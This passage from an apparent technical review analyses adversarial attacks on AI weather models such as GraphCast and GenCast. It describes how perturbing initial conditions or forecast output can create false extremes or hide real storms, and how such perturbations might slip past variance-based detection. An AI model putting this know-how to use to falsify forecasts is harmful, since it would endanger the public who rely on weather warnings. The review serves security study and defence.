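| Imgrund and colleagues' step sizes | 30% | 15% | 0.0449 | 10% | 70% | 0.0499 |
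| Cyc-Attack | 56% | 5% | 0.0003 | 75% | 8% | 0.0002 |

A fifth method, which estimated gradients using random trials rather than back-propagation, detected none of the targets in the ten samples after about an hour and a half.

Distance weighting accounts for much of the advantage. Without it, detection on the ten samples fell from 75% to 3%, and the mean change rose about a thousandfold. Without the widened target, detection fell to 50%. Detection on the larger set also seems to fall steeply without distance weighting, but all six figures published for that test are identical to those for projected gradient descent. One row may have been copied by mistake, so the ten-sample result is safer to rely on.

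The mean changes, in standardised units, look tiny, apparently because they are averaged over the whole globe. A change of three standard deviations in one value out of every 10,000 would give a mean of 0.0003. Cyc-Attack could change any value by up to ten standard deviations. When Deng and colleagues reduced this limit to one standard deviation, detection on the ten samples fell to 43%, and with a limit of 0.3 it was 14%. They acknowledge that moving a cyclone's path takes relatively large changes.

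The attacker makes all these changes to GraphCast's output, after the model has run. To move a cyclone, the attacker lowers the pressure, warms the air and strengthens the wind along the new path, and does the reverse along the old one. The same editing would work on the output of a physics-based model, so the results in the table are evidence of a weakness in how a tracker processes altered files, not of how GraphCast responds to its initial condition. They matter where one organisation produces forecasts, another runs the tracker, and someone can alter the data in between.

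The editing may also be easier to notice than it appears from the tracks alone. The stand-in does not use rainfall or humidity, so moving either would not improve the search's result. A forecaster who checked the rain map would probably still see the cyclone's rain on its old path.

### From the altered forecast to the initial condition

To attack GraphCast itself, someone has to find an initial condition from which the model produces the altered forecast. Deng and colleagues propose using Cyc-Attack's output as an intermediate target for a second search, which minimises

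*L*(track) + λ · *L*(forecast)

over changes to the input within a fixed limit. The first term compares the stand-in's storm locations with the target path, the second compares GraphCast's forecast with the altered one, and λ sets their relative weight. Both terms turned out to be necessary. With the first alone, the search removed the original cyclone but did not create the new path. With the second alone, it created part of the new path but did not fully remove the old one. The full method therefore removes the original track first, then builds the target track, then refines both together.

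Changing the input is much harder than editing the output, where the attacker can alter every time step separately. GraphCast takes only two atmospheric states as input, and a change to them has to keep the cyclone on the false path through the rest of the forecast. Deng and colleagues first tried this on Hurricane Delta of 2020. The attack removed most of the original path and matched the first two steps of the target path, but the cyclone then turned back towards its original end point.

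A November 2026 revision reports results of the second search on ten storms. Cyc-Attack had a detection rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 24%, compared with 4% and 64% for a baseline method. Cyc-Attack's rates equal 11/17 and 4/17, which suggests that they were calculated from few tracks. Only about 38% of target locations matched, and targets far from the original path failed, as with Hurricane Zeta.

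These results show that changing GraphCast's input can steer a cyclone in its forecast, at least over moderate distances. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, also steered cyclone tracks by changing GraphCast's initial condition, though with unrealistic gradients of temperature and wind. But Deng and colleagues allowed input values to change by up to three standard deviations. If the scale is the same as in FABLE, two-metre temperature could change by more than 60 °C at a single point. The actual changes may be much smaller, but the limit is loose enough to allow major changes to the atmosphere around the cyclone. A good physics-based model given the same altered input might then forecast a different path too, as with Arif and colleagues' unlimited attack on FourCastNet.

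## Attacking a forecast made of random samples

GenCast draws its forecasts at random, so a perturbation has to work for draws the attacker cannot know in advance, and the attacker has to compute gradients through a much longer chain of network calls than in GraphCast. Imgrund and colleagues dealt with both problems in an attack they presented at the ACM CCS security conference in October 2025.

### How GenCast draws a 12-hour step

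GenCast (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) generates the change in the weather over the next 12 hours and adds it to the present state. For rainfall, it generates the 12-hour total directly. Each variable is scaled so that its typical change is 1, and the process starts from a field of noise with a standard deviation of 80. In each call, the network estimates the noise-free change from the current field, the noise level and the two input states. The software then moves the field part of the way towards the estimate, lowers the noise level and calls the network again. It works through 20 noise levels, ending at 0.03, with two calls at each level except the last, so one 12-hour step takes 39 calls.

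Consider a single temperature value. Suppose that, given the present weather, it should rise by 2 units, with a standard deviation of 1. At noise level σ, the best estimate of the clean change is a weighted average of the noisy value and 2, just as assimilation weights an observation against a short-range forecast. The 2, which comes from the initial condition, has a weight of

σ²/(1 + σ²).

The weight on the initial condition is 0.9998 at a noise level of 80 and 0.0009 at 0.03, so the early estimates depend almost entirely on the initial condition and the late ones almost entirely on the value that earlier calls produced. The final value is about 2.7 if the noise starts at 60 and about 1.5 if it starts at −40. Both are plausible rises, and an ensemble would contain many such values scattered around 2.

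To attack a two-day forecast, someone would have to back-propagate through four of these 12-hour steps, or 156 network calls, and keep the intermediate results of every call in memory. A 50-step search would need 7,800 forward passes and as many backward passes. GenCast's developers avoided back-propagating through such a chain by training the network on individual calls and a single 12-hour step, whereas they had trained GraphCast by back-propagating through up to 12 forecast steps.

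Randomness adds a second obstacle. A gradient computed for one draw of noise shows how to change the forecast from that draw, but a forecast from another draw may respond differently. Fixing the starting noise would not solve this, because GenCast's sampling procedure also adds a little fresh noise between calls to its network.

### A shorter chain of calls

Two earlier attacks on diffusion models replaced the long chain with a single call at a randomly chosen noise level. AdvDM protects pictures from image generators that imitate an artist's style, and DP-Attacker disrupts models that control robots. This shortcut copies the way diffusion models are trained, but it gives an unreliable gradient. In the temperature example, a single call at a noise level of 0.5 gives the initial condition a weight of only 0.2, so the attacker would greatly underestimate its influence. At a noise level of 80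 the weight is nearly 1, but the estimate is the average of all possible outcomes, which may not resemble any of them. For example, heavy rain whose position is uncertain becomes light rain over a wide area.

Imgrund and colleagues divide the range of noise levels into intervals (two in their experiments) and draw one level from each. They start with noise at the highest level drawn, let the network reduce it to the next, and continue down to zero. With GenCast's schedule, the boundary between the two intervals is at a noise level of about 4.5, so the first network call always depends mainly on the initial condition and the second adds detail. If the two levels are 20 and 0.5, raising the expected change in the temperature example by 1 raises the result by 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the complete chain.

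With two calls per 12-hour step, a two-day forecast takes eight calls, and the whole search takes 400 in each direction. The researchers used the shortened chain only to find the perturbation, and ran GenCast itself to measure the effect.

The search draws new noise levels and new noise at each of its 50 steps. It keeps a running average of the gradients, so that effects common to most draws tend to outweigh those specific to one. The step size falls along a cosine curve from twice the budget to a fiftieth of it. The search can change both of GenCast's input states, the present one and the one from 12 hours earlier.

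After each step, a projection brings the perturbation back within the budget, separately for each variable. It first subtracts the average change over the globe, so an attacker who warms one region must cool another. Then, if the standard deviation is above the limit, it shrinks all the changes by the same factor. Suppose four grid points have changes of +3, −1, +1 and +1, and the limit is 0.5. Subtracting the average leaves +2, −2, 0 and 0, which have a standard deviation of 1.41, and shrinking them gives +0.71, −0.71, 0 and 0.

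### False extremes in 100 cities

For the main experiment, Imgrund and colleagues randomly picked 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and, for each, a random time in 2022, a year outside GenCast's training data. They then perturbed the states two days earlier to raise the forecast wind, temperature or rainfall at that place's grid point. Testing each of the three variables with five perturbation budgets gave 1,500 attacks. They used the 1° version of GenCast and took the median change over a five-member ensemble.

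Their threshold for an extreme is a departure from the normal value for the place and date. To set it, they took the largest departure in each year of the ERA5 record, found the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima at every grid point, and averaged it over the globe. This is far stricter than the top 1% of measurements, which is how they describe it, because a location exceeds the 99th percentile of its own yearly maxima about once in a hundred years. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) puts the rainfall threshold at about 67 mm in 12 hours and reports only 219 events above it worldwide in 2022.

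The budget limits how much the perturbation may increase the estimated noise in the initial condition, and is at most 0.25%. The figures below are averages over the 100 places.

| Variable | Budget at which the average forecast becomes extreme | Average increase at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Wind at 10 metres | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s |
| Temperature at 2 metres | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
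| Rainfall in 12 hours | below 0.05% | 221 mm |

An increase of 30.7 metres per second would bring winds in most places close to hurricane strength, and 221 mm is more than three times the threshold for extreme rain. Imgrund and colleagues describe the wind as a 12-hour average, but only the rainfall in GenCast's training data is accumulated over 12 hours, so the wind figure is better understood as the wind at one moment.

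GenCast's random sampling therefore offers little protection against an attacker who has its weights. But at the largest budget, some of the false forecasts must be so extreme that a forecaster would reject them at once. Adding 24.6 °C to an ordinary 33 °C afternoon in Ho Chi Minh City would give nearly 58 °C, hotter than any air temperature ever measured. The results at smaller budgets are more worrying, because a forecast just above the threshold for an extreme is rare but believable.

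The averages also don't show how often an attack succeeds. An average increase above the threshold could come from a moderate effect in nearly every city or a very large effect in some of them. The paper gives confidence intervals for the averages, but not the share of the 100 cities in which the forecast became extreme.

AdvDM and DP-Attacker, adapted to GenCast and given the same budgets, did much worse. Neither reached the threshold for wind or rain, and only DP-Attacker reached it for temperature. The gap grew with the budget and was largest for rain. Tests with these older methods alone would have made GenCast look fairly robust.

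To find out which parts of their method mattered, the researchers removed each in turn and repeated 200 of the attacks. The table shows the remaining effect as a share of the full attack's effect.

| Version of the attack | Wind | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the averaged direction and shrinking steps | 89.3% | 93.1% | 54.4% |
| With a single noise level | 59.3% | 71.6% | 33.9% |
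| Without either | 56.0% | 62.9% | 18.4% |

The two noise levels contribute more than the improved search for all three variables, which supports the idea that poor gradients were the main obstacle. Using a single noise level weakens the attack most for rainfall, probably because heavy rain disappears when the network averages over possible outcomes. Each part seems to work largely on its own, since the separate losses roughly multiply. For rainfall, 54.4% of 33.9% is 18.4%, which is the share of the attack's effect that remained without either part. Imgrund and colleagues instead attribute the attack's strength to the interplay of the two.

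Places farther from the equator needed larger perturbations on average. The trend is statistically significant but small, and even at the most resistant latitudes the perturbations needed were within the largest budget. The researchers suspect the cause is the grid, whose points are evenly spaced in degrees and therefore closer together near the poles, but they did not test this. They suggest a more even mesh, like the one GenCast already uses internally, though they don't expect it to remove the vulnerability. Other explanations are possible. For example, warm tropical air holds more moisture, so a smaller perturbation may be enough to make a model forecast extreme rain there. The published trend averages all three variables, so it can't show whether rain is responsible.

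### Hiding real events

Raising the value at one grid point is simpler than removing a large weather system that a model has correctly forecast. Imgrund and colleagues tried to remove three historical events from forecasts, starting two and a half days before each event peaked and using the largest budget.

Cyclone Amphan struck India and Bangladesh in May 2020. GenCast correctly forecast that it would intensify and bring heavy rain. The attack minimised rainfall over the region in the storm's path, and the perturbed forecast showed no rain there. In the earlier forecast steps, the storm dropped its rain over the ocean and weakened before it reached land, so a forecaster viewing the whole sequence would have seen it decay rather than suddenly disappear.

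The second event was the European heat wave of 2006. The attack targeted only its eastern part, but the heat disappeared from the forecast for neighbouring areas too. Forecast temperatures around the North Sea fell to between 5 and 10 °C, implausibly cold for a summer heat wave. They fell too far because the loss had no target value, and the researchers suggest specifying one. The attack can remove a heat wave from a forecast, but the forecast it produced here would have aroused suspicion.

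For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the loss rewarded weaker wind where the storm was forecast to come ashore near New Orleans and stronger wind at another point on the coast. In the perturbed forecast, the hurricane moved toward the second point. The researchers tracked it by its lowest sea-level pressure, which the loss did not include, so GenCast had moved the pressure minimum along with the wind. This is better evidence of a displaced storm than a patch of strong wind would be, but weaker than a track from TempestExtremes, which also checks for warm air aloft and for wind that lasts.

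The perturbation moved GenCast's forecasts of the heat wave and Katrina away from what happened, even though both events were in its training data, which run from 1979 to 2018. Amphan and all the cases in the 100 cities came after the training period, so the attack does not depend on the event being in the training data. But one example of each kind shows only that such an attack is possible.

Ueyama and colleagues have since run the attack on a larger set of real storms, all 219 extreme rainfall events of 2022, in boxes about 4° wide. They were looking for small changes to the atmosphere that might prevent a flood, and used the attack for comparison. Their more restricted version could change only temperature and wind, in one of the two input states, 12 hours before the rain. Forecast rainfall in the boxes still fell by 95% on average, and every grid point that had been above the threshold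 for extreme rain dropped below it.

In the forecasts for India and Mozambique, almost no rain fell in the box, and the surrounding areas received no more than before. A real disturbance that kept rain away from one place would normally send some of it elsewhere. Amphan's more gradual decay may be partly due to the longer lead time, since a forecast of a single 12-hour step cannot show a storm weakening gradually. The network's internal activations approached their normal pattern for real weather over the first 13 or 14 stages of noise removal, then departed sharply from it, both inside and outside the box.

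Their alternative steers GenCast while it is removing the noise. At each stage but the last, the software nudges the estimate of the clean change towards less rain, and the network continues from there. The perturbation is the difference between the steered and ordinary results. With strong steering, this also brought every point below the threshold. Rainfall in the boxes fell by 80%, and the error elsewhere on the globe was about a fifth of the attack's. Steering took 8.4 seconds per event, compared with 14.1 for the attack. GenCast's random sampling thus gives an attacker a second place to intervene when computing a perturbation.

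### What it means to mislead an ensemble

Suppose five members forecast temperatures of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 °C. The median is 22 °C and the spread is 1.6 °C. A perturbation that adds 20 °C to the three warmest members raises the median to 42 °C, and so does one that adds 20 °C to all five. The first also increases the spread to 12 °C, and a forecaster can see that the ensemble has split into two groups. The second leaves the spread at 1.6 °C, so the forecast appears as certain as before.

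Imgrund and colleagues report only the median, so their results do not distinguish between these cases. Their perturbations may move most members, because the search uses new noise at every step and so favours changes that work for many draws. But they did not publish the spread of the attacked ensembles, which a forecaster would look at. Price and colleagues found that GenCast's spread usually matches the size of its errors, so users have good reason to trust a narrow ensemble and be wary of a wide one.

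An attacker could also hide a dangerous storm while hardly changing the median. If most members forecast fine weather and only a few forecast the storm, the attacker could remove it from those few, which would also shrink the spread. The loss would then have to depend on several members at once, for example on the strongest wind in any of them. Imgrund and colleagues did not try this, and measuring only the median would not reveal it.

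The number of ensemble members an attacker must change depends on how people use the forecast. In a standard decision model, a user should prepare for an event when its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would avoid. Price and colleagues consider ratios of 0.01 to 0.2 typical for severe weather. In their heat wave example, the ratio is 0.05, so a user with 50 members should prepare if at least three forecast the heat wave. An attacker can therefore cause a false alarm by changing three members, but to hide a heat wave that all 50 forecast, the attacker must remove it from at least 48. For a cyclone with a ratio of 0.01, one member is enough to justify preparing, so an attacker must remove the cyclone from all 50.

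An attacker must alter about half of the members to change the median, which is more than are needed for a false alarm but far fewer than are needed for concealment. The results from the 100 cities are therefore strong evidence that an attacker could cause false alarms, but the three concealment cases do not show that a user of a large ensemble would have been deceived.

Five members are too few to show how an attack would affect a larger ensemble. Suppose a perturbation has a 90% chance of removing a storm from any given member. In an ensemble of 50, about five members would still show the storm, and anyone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 would still prepare. In an ensemble of five, all the members would lose the storm 59% of the time, and the attack would look like a complete success. Even if all five members change in one test, the true share of members that the attack changes could still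 be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The median of five members is noisier than the median of 50, but much of the noise cancels when averaged over 100 cities, so a larger ensemble would probably have shown similar average increases. Results for individual members would have been more informative still, because each combination of variable and budget involved 500 members in total, enough to estimate the typical share that changed to within a few percentage points. Estimating the tails of a single forecast, which matter for decisions about severe weather, would still require an ensemble of operational size.

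When Price and colleagues tested GenCast with 50 members, they also varied the members' initial conditions slightly, using differences among the ten analyses that accompany ERA5. The published attack optimises the perturbation for one pair of states, so it might be less effective when the initial conditions vary, though an attacker could vary them during the search too. The reduction in effect may be small, since GenCast also forecasts fairly well when all members start from the same analysis and differ only in their noise.

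A real storm would be harder to hide in an ensemble that mixes learned and physics-based members. In NOAA's hybrid, half of the members come from a physics-based model. If an attack removed the storm from all the learned members and changed none of the others, the storm would keep a probability of up to 50%, which few users would ignore. An attack could still cause a false alarm, because a false storm added to all the learned members would have a probability of 50%.

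### Conditions the experiments leave out

Imgrund and colleagues list several limits of their attack. It requires the model's weights and access to the assimilated grid, and it extends only to the model's output, which weather services usually correct statistically before issuing a forecast. The researchers doubt that this correction would undo the effect, since it would start from the altered forecast.

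The attacker would also have to keep up the deception from cycle to cycle, because a forecasting centre replaces its forecast every few hours. Forecasters would probably dismiss a false storm as a model error if it appeared in one forecast and was gone from the next. Imgrund and colleagues point out two ways that attacking over several cycles could also help the attacker, though they tested neither. An early change may carry over from one analysis to the next, and the attacker could spread a perturbation over several cycles in smaller amounts.

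The attacker also has to compute the perturbation before the analysis exists. The proposed solution is to forecast the coming states from earlier ones and optimise the perturbation for those. The real analysis would then differ slightly from the forecast one, by about the error of a short-range forecast. That error is much larger than the perturbation, so the perturbation might lose its effect when added to the real analysis. The published results do not include a test of this.

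The tests used the 1° model, but forecasters would want the 0.25° version. Price and colleagues built that version by training a network at 1° and then fine-tuning it on the finer grid, with almost no change to its design, so the two may share weaknesses. But the finer model has about 16 times as many grid points, which gives an attacker more values to change and means each gradient requires more computation.

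### Newer probabilistic models

Newer models don't need GenCast's long chain of calls. Google's FGN, which *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compares with GenCast, generates each forecast step with a single call, as does the ensemble version of AIFS. With six-hour steps, such a model produces a two-day forecast in eight calls, the same number as in the shortened GenCast chain. The gradient is then exact for the noise used to generate that forecast. The software for computing it already exists, because training such a model involves back-propagating through complete samples.

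An attacker of a one-call model would still have to find a perturbation that works for many random draws, and could use a running average to do so, as in the GenCast attack. One-call models take less computing to attack, but they are not necessarily more sensitive. They might respond less strongly than GenCast to the same change in the initial condition, and the GenCast results don't show whether they do. Testing this would take less computing than the original experiment.

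Model weights have not become much harder to obtain either. In August 2026, Google released its cyclone model as open source (Google DeepMind, *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, 2026). A month later it introduced WeatherNext 3, which succeeds its earlier global models and supplies forecasts to Search, Maps and the Gemini assistant (Google, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026).

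The new model also gives an attacker satellite data to alter. *WeatherNext 3*, the accompanying paper, describes how the model takes in recent data from geostationary satellites as well as an analysis, so that it can start a new forecast every hour. Imgrund and colleagues had expected learned systems to move towards using observations directly. Anyone with the weights of such a system could compute gradients for the satellite data, and assimilation would no longer dilute the changes they made to it.

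Imgrund and colleagues wrote in their paper that they had begun a disclosure process with the GenCast team and hoped to work with it on countermeasures. Google DeepMind is not known to have responded publicly.

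## How small the perturbations are

Imgrund and colleagues write that their attack on GenCast changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. Arif and colleagues describe their perturbations of FourCastNet as smaller than random noise that hardly affects the model. Deng and colleagues report that the cyclone attack on GraphCast changes the initial condition by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. All three descriptions suggest a subtle change, but each uses a different measure. The GenCast perturbation probably changes each altered value by less than a tenth of a degree, and the FourCastNet ones by more than ten degrees.

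### Measures of size

On a temperature map with 10,000 grid points, one perturbation might add 0.1 °C at every point, and another might add 10 °C at a single point.

| Measure | 0.1 °C everywhere | 10 °C at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 0.1 °C | 10 °C |
| Mean absolute change | 0.1 °C | 0.001 °C |
| Root-mean-square change | 0.1 °C | 0.1 °C |
| Share of values changed | 100% | 0.01% |

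The root-mean-square change is the square root of the average squared change, so it gives more weight to large changes than the mean does. It is the same for both perturbations, although a forecaster would probably overlook the first and notice the second. The second perturbation is far smaller than the first when measured by the mean change or the share of values changed, but a hundred times larger when measured by the largest change.

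Whether a change of 0.1 °C is small depends on what it is compared with. The most useful comparison is with the analysis error, because an initial condition altered by much less than that is about as close to the true atmosphere as the original. Nobody can measure the analysis error directly, so forecasting centres estimate it. They also choose the initial differences among ensemble members to represent it, so the initial ensemble spread can serve as a second comparison. The background error is somewhat larger than the analysis error, so a perturbation looks slightly smaller relative to it.

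Errors in a modern global analysis are very roughly 1 °C or less for temperature, 1 to 2 metres per second for wind and 1 hPa or less for sea-level pressure. The initial spread of an ensemble is similar, and both are larger where observations are sparse and around intense storms. Reference values of 1 °C and 1 metre per second are accurate enough here, because the published perturbations differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred.

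### Percentages and standard deviations

Zhang and colleagues describe their gradient-sign perturbation of FourCastNet as a change of roughly 5%. The figure refers to the model's standardised inputs, in which 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation, or about 1 °C for two-metre temperature. A change of 5% in the temperature itself would depend on the unit, since 5% of 15 °C is 0.75 °C if calculated in Celsius but 14 °C if calculated in kelvin.

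The standard deviation of 21 °C is so large because it includes the contrast between the poles and the tropics. It is a poor measure of how much the temperature varies at one place, and a much worse measure of how accurately that temperature is known. A perturbation of 0.05 standard deviations is about 1 °C, which is as large as a typical analysis error.

For rain, the standard deviation is an even poorer guide to how small a perturbation is. In the North American data used for FABLE, the standard deviation of rainfall is about 40 times the median and about a fiftieth of the maximum. A change of one standard deviation would turn a typical dry day into a wet one but would hardly alter a severe storm. Deng and colleagues take logarithms of the rainfall before attacking the model, which reduces the problem.

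FABLE's temperature attacks on the retrained FourCastNet were smaller than the gradient-sign ones. The better search methods changed the input by an average of 0.021 standard deviations, or about 0.4 °C. This is fairly small compared with the model's average forecast error of 1.8 °C in ordinary use, but still around half the size of a typical analysis error.

### What 0.25% means in the GenCast attack

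The attack limits the standard deviation of its changes, not their number, so it can alter every value in both input states. The abstract is therefore wrong to describe the attack as changing under 0.1% of measurements. One atmospheric state in the experiment has 65,160 grid points and more than 5 million values, of which 0.1% would be about 5,000. The 0.1% figure seems to come from the noise levels at which forecasts became extreme on average, which were about 0.08% for wind and temperature and less than 0.05% for rain.

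Imgrund and colleagues chose the limit to represent one satellite. They assume that each satellite accounts for about 1% of the total observation error, because about 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's analyses. They use the background error as a cautious stand-in for the observation error and set the limit at 0.25%. This estimate is based on averages, not on a simulation of what assimilation would do with one satellite's data, and a satellite that supplies 1% of the error may not be able to produce an arbitrary pattern in every variable. Ueyama and colleagues nevertheless repeat the comparison to a single satellite.

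To estimate the background error, Imgrund and colleagues run GenCast for one 12-hour step, subtract the ERA5 state for that time and average the squared differences for each variable. This estimate may be a little high. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the error of one random member has twice the variance of the error of the ensemble average. The standard deviation from a single member is therefore about 40% larger than the error of the best available forecast.

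The remaining question is what the percentage measures. Let σ be the standard deviation of the background error and ε that of the perturbation. Independent errors add as squares, so the total standard deviation after an attack is

√(σ² + ε²).

The paper defines ε as the standard deviation of the added noise and gives the limit as ε ≤ 0.25%, which suggests ε is 0.0025σ. But it also calls the limit an "increase in noise", the label on its graphs. If this means the total standard deviation rises by 0.25%, then ε = σ√(1.0025² − 1), or 0.071σ. If it means the variance rises by 0.25%, ε is 0.05σ.

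| Meaning of the percentage | ε at 0.25% | ε at 0.08% |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the perturbation relative to the background error | 0.0025σ | 0.0008σ |
| Rise in total variance | 0.050σ | 0.028σ |
| Rise in total standard deviation | 0.071σ | 0.040σ |

The first and last meanings differ by a factor of 28. The paper's own detection test makes it possible to choose between them.

### The variance test

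Imgrund and colleagues asked whether a forecasting centre could notice the extra noise. They assumed that the natural errors are independent and normally distributed, with a constant variance that the centre knows exactly. The test divides each squared error by that variance and adds up the results. For *n* values without an attack, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with a mean of about *n*. The measured variance differs from the true one by a typical relative amount of

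√(2/*n*).

The test raises an alarm if the sum is improbably high. The researchers applied it to the smallest perturbation that made each forecast extreme. They estimated that perturbation by interpolating between the tested budgets, or by extrapolating when even the largest budget was too small.

| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
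| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

*Probability that the variance test detects the attack.*

The relative sampling error of the variance, √(2/*n*), is 0.55% for the 65,160 values of a single variable and 0.063% for 5 million values. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.0025σ would raise the variance by only 0.0025², or 0.0006%. That is a hundredth of the smaller sampling error, so the variance test would flag an attacked state no more often than an untouched one.

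The published detection rates are incompatible with this meaning. DP-Attacker made the average temperature forecast extreme within the 0.25% limit, yet the test detected the attack 46% of the time. Frequent false alarms cannot explain that rate, because the test flagged only 0.2% of the rainfall attacks and must flag untouched states even less often. Some cities needed larger perturbations than the average, but under this meaning an attack would need at least 17 times the largest budget to be detected half the time.

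A rise in the total standard deviation fits the published detection rates much better. A rise of 0.08% increases the variance by 0.16%, which is 2.5 sampling errors for 5 million values. For rain, a rise of 0.05% increases the variance by 0.10%, or 1.6 sampling errors. The paper does not give the alarm threshold, but a threshold 4.4 sampling errors above the normal value would give detection rates of 3.1% and 0.24%, close to the published rates of about 3% and 0.20%. With only 65,160 values, the two increases would be 0.29 and 0.18 sampling errors, too close together to produce a fifteenfold difference in detection.

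A rise in variance fits about as well if *n* counts the 10 million values in both input states and the threshold is 3.7 sampling errors. Both calculations simplify by treating the average attack as typical. Either way, the standard deviation of the largest perturbations is 5 to 7% of the background error, and that of perturbations that just produce extreme wind or heat is about 3 to 4%. If the background error is 1 °C for temperature and 1 metre per second for wind, the largest budget allows typical changes of 0.05 to 0.07 °C and 0.05 to 0.07 metres per second.

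The detection rates show only what the percentages meant in the test, and the attack program could have scaled its perturbations differently. The size of the forecast changes provides a rough check. If the forecast responds in proportion to small changes, a computed pattern can change it at most √*N* times as much as random noise of the same root-mean-square size, where *N* is the number of input values. For 10 million values, that limit is about 3,200.

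A perturbation of 0.0025σ could then have at most 8 times the effect of random noise as large as the background error. The attack raised the temperature by an average of 24.6 °C, so this noise would have to change the two-day forecast for a typical city by at least 3 °C. For a perturbation of 0.071σ, that minimum is only about 0.1 °C.

The smaller sensitivity is more plausible, although proportionality is a crude assumption when forecast changes are this large. Other learned models are robust to random noise. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025), noise of up to 10% left the storm's structure and track mostly intact. Running GenCast with random noise as large as its background error would test its sensitivity directly.

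### Larger perturbations and single points

The low detection rates apply only to perturbations just large enough to make a forecast extreme. The most dramatic false extremes, and all three attempts to hide real events, used the largest budget. If that budget raises the standard deviation by 0.25%, it raises the variance by 0.5%, or 7.9 sampling errors. With the threshold inferred above, the same test would detect more than 99.9% of such attacks. If the budget instead raises the variance by 0.25%, the test would detect about 97%.

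Imgrund and colleagues conclude from their test that an attack would likely evade statistical detection, but their assumptions support this only for the smaller perturbations.

The limit also allows large changes in small areas. A perturbation of 0.071σ spread evenly over the globe is tiny, but the same limit allows changes of 0.7σ if they are confined to 1% of the grid points, and 2.2σ if they are confined to 0.1%, or 65 points. A single point could change by as much as 18σ, or 18 °C if σ is 1 °C. The published results do not give the largest change at any point, so they do not show how much the search concentrated the perturbations.

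Equal weighting of grid points adds to this freedom. On a 1° grid, about a third of the points lie poleward of 60° latitude, in only 13% of the Earth's area. An attacker who leaves these points unchanged can make larger changes elsewhere and still keep the global average low.

### Correlated errors and the test's assumptions

Real background errors are not independent. If a short-range forecast is too warm at one point, it is usually too warm at the neighbouring points and levels as well, so 5 million values provide far fewer than 5 million independent pieces of evidence. For normally distributed errors with the same variance, the effective number is

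*n*² / Σρᵢⱼ²,

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of values *i* and *j*, and the sum runs over all pairs, including each value with itself. If the errors formed blocks of 100 identical values, 5 million values would count as 50,000. The sampling error would rise from 0.063% to 0.63%, and a variance increase of 0.16% would be lost in it.

Uncertainty about the normal error level would be an even greater problem. A centre that misjudged the standard deviation of its errors by 1% would misjudge the variance by 2%, more than twelve times the increase it was looking for. Errors also change with the season, the weather and the observations available. The published detection rates for a test that only adds up squared errors are therefore too high for real conditions, as Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge.

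A centre that knows how the errors are correlated can, however, use those correlations to look for a perturbation. Suppose the errors at two neighbouring points each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Their difference then has a variance of only 0.02. Adding 0.07 at one point and subtracting 0.07 at the other raises the average squared error at each point by just 0.5%, but it changes the difference by 0.14, which nearly doubles the average squared difference. Correlation therefore makes a perturbation easier to find if it is rougher than the natural errors, but harder to find if it varies as smoothly as they do.

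The variance test also ignores the direction of the perturbation. A defender who knew the pattern could add up its millions of tiny changes, just as the attacker does. If the errors were independent, the signal would be ε√*N* and the noise would be σ. With ε at 0.04σ and 10 million values, the signal would be about 130 times the noise.

Defenders do not know the attacker's target and can compare the analysis only with an estimate of the true atmosphere. But they could compute the perturbation patterns for likely targets, such as extreme wind in a large city. The case that Imgrund and colleagues call the best for the defender is therefore the best only for a test of total variance.

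### WAAPO and the noise it is compared with

Arif and colleagues measure their WAAPO perturbations of FourCastNet against random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, which the model's developers had used to start an ensemble. They divide the total size of the perturbation, the square root of its summed squares, by the expected total size of the noise:

ratio = ‖δ‖ / (0.3 × √(number of latitudes × number of longitudes × number of variables)).

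The ratio of perturbation to noise is 0.565 when the attack can change two-metre temperature over the whole globe, and 0.105 when it is limited to the rectangle over South America. Arif and colleagues conclude that both perturbations are smaller than the noise and call them ostensibly imperceptible. But the noise affects all 20 variables everywhere, while each perturbation affects only one variable, and the second covers only 6% of the map.

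The paper does not convert the ratios into degrees, but its formula can be used to do so. Multiplying 0.565 by 0.3 gives a root-mean-square change of 0.17 standard deviations over all 20 variables. If only one variable changes, its root-mean-square change is √20, or about 4.5, times as large, which is 0.76 standard deviations. Using the standard deviation of 21 °C from FABLE, this is 16 °C.

For the regional attack, the same steps give 0.14 standard deviations over the whole temperature map. The rectangle contains 60,000 of just over a million points, so concentrating the perturbation there multiplies it by a further 4.2, to 0.59 standard deviations, or 12 °C. For the values it alters, WAAPO's perturbation is therefore two to two and a half times as large as the noise.

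These conversions assume that Arif and colleagues calculated the ratios with their stated formula, in standardised units and counting the noise in all 20 variables. If they counted only the noise in two-metre temperature, the typical changes would be 3.6 °C for the globe and 2.8 °C for the rectangle, still several times larger than a typical analysis error.

The noise is also a lenient standard for judging the size of a perturbation. A standard deviation of 0.3 corresponds to random temperature changes of about 6 °C at every grid point, far more than the initial spread of an operational ensemble. FourCastNet's tolerance of such noise is evidence that it smooths out random changes, but it does not make a perturbation of similar size realistic. A meteorologist comparing the altered map with station reports from South America would find discrepancies of about 12 °C, even if the changes blended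 smoothly into their surroundings.

### Size in the cyclone attack on GraphCast

Deng and colleagues steered cyclones by changing sea-level pressure, winds from 10 metres above the ground to 300 hPa, and temperature and geopotential at 300 and 500 hPa in GraphCast's initial condition. They did not change two-metre temperature. With changes limited to three standard deviations, the mean absolute change was 0.0502, compared with 0.4337 for the baseline attack.

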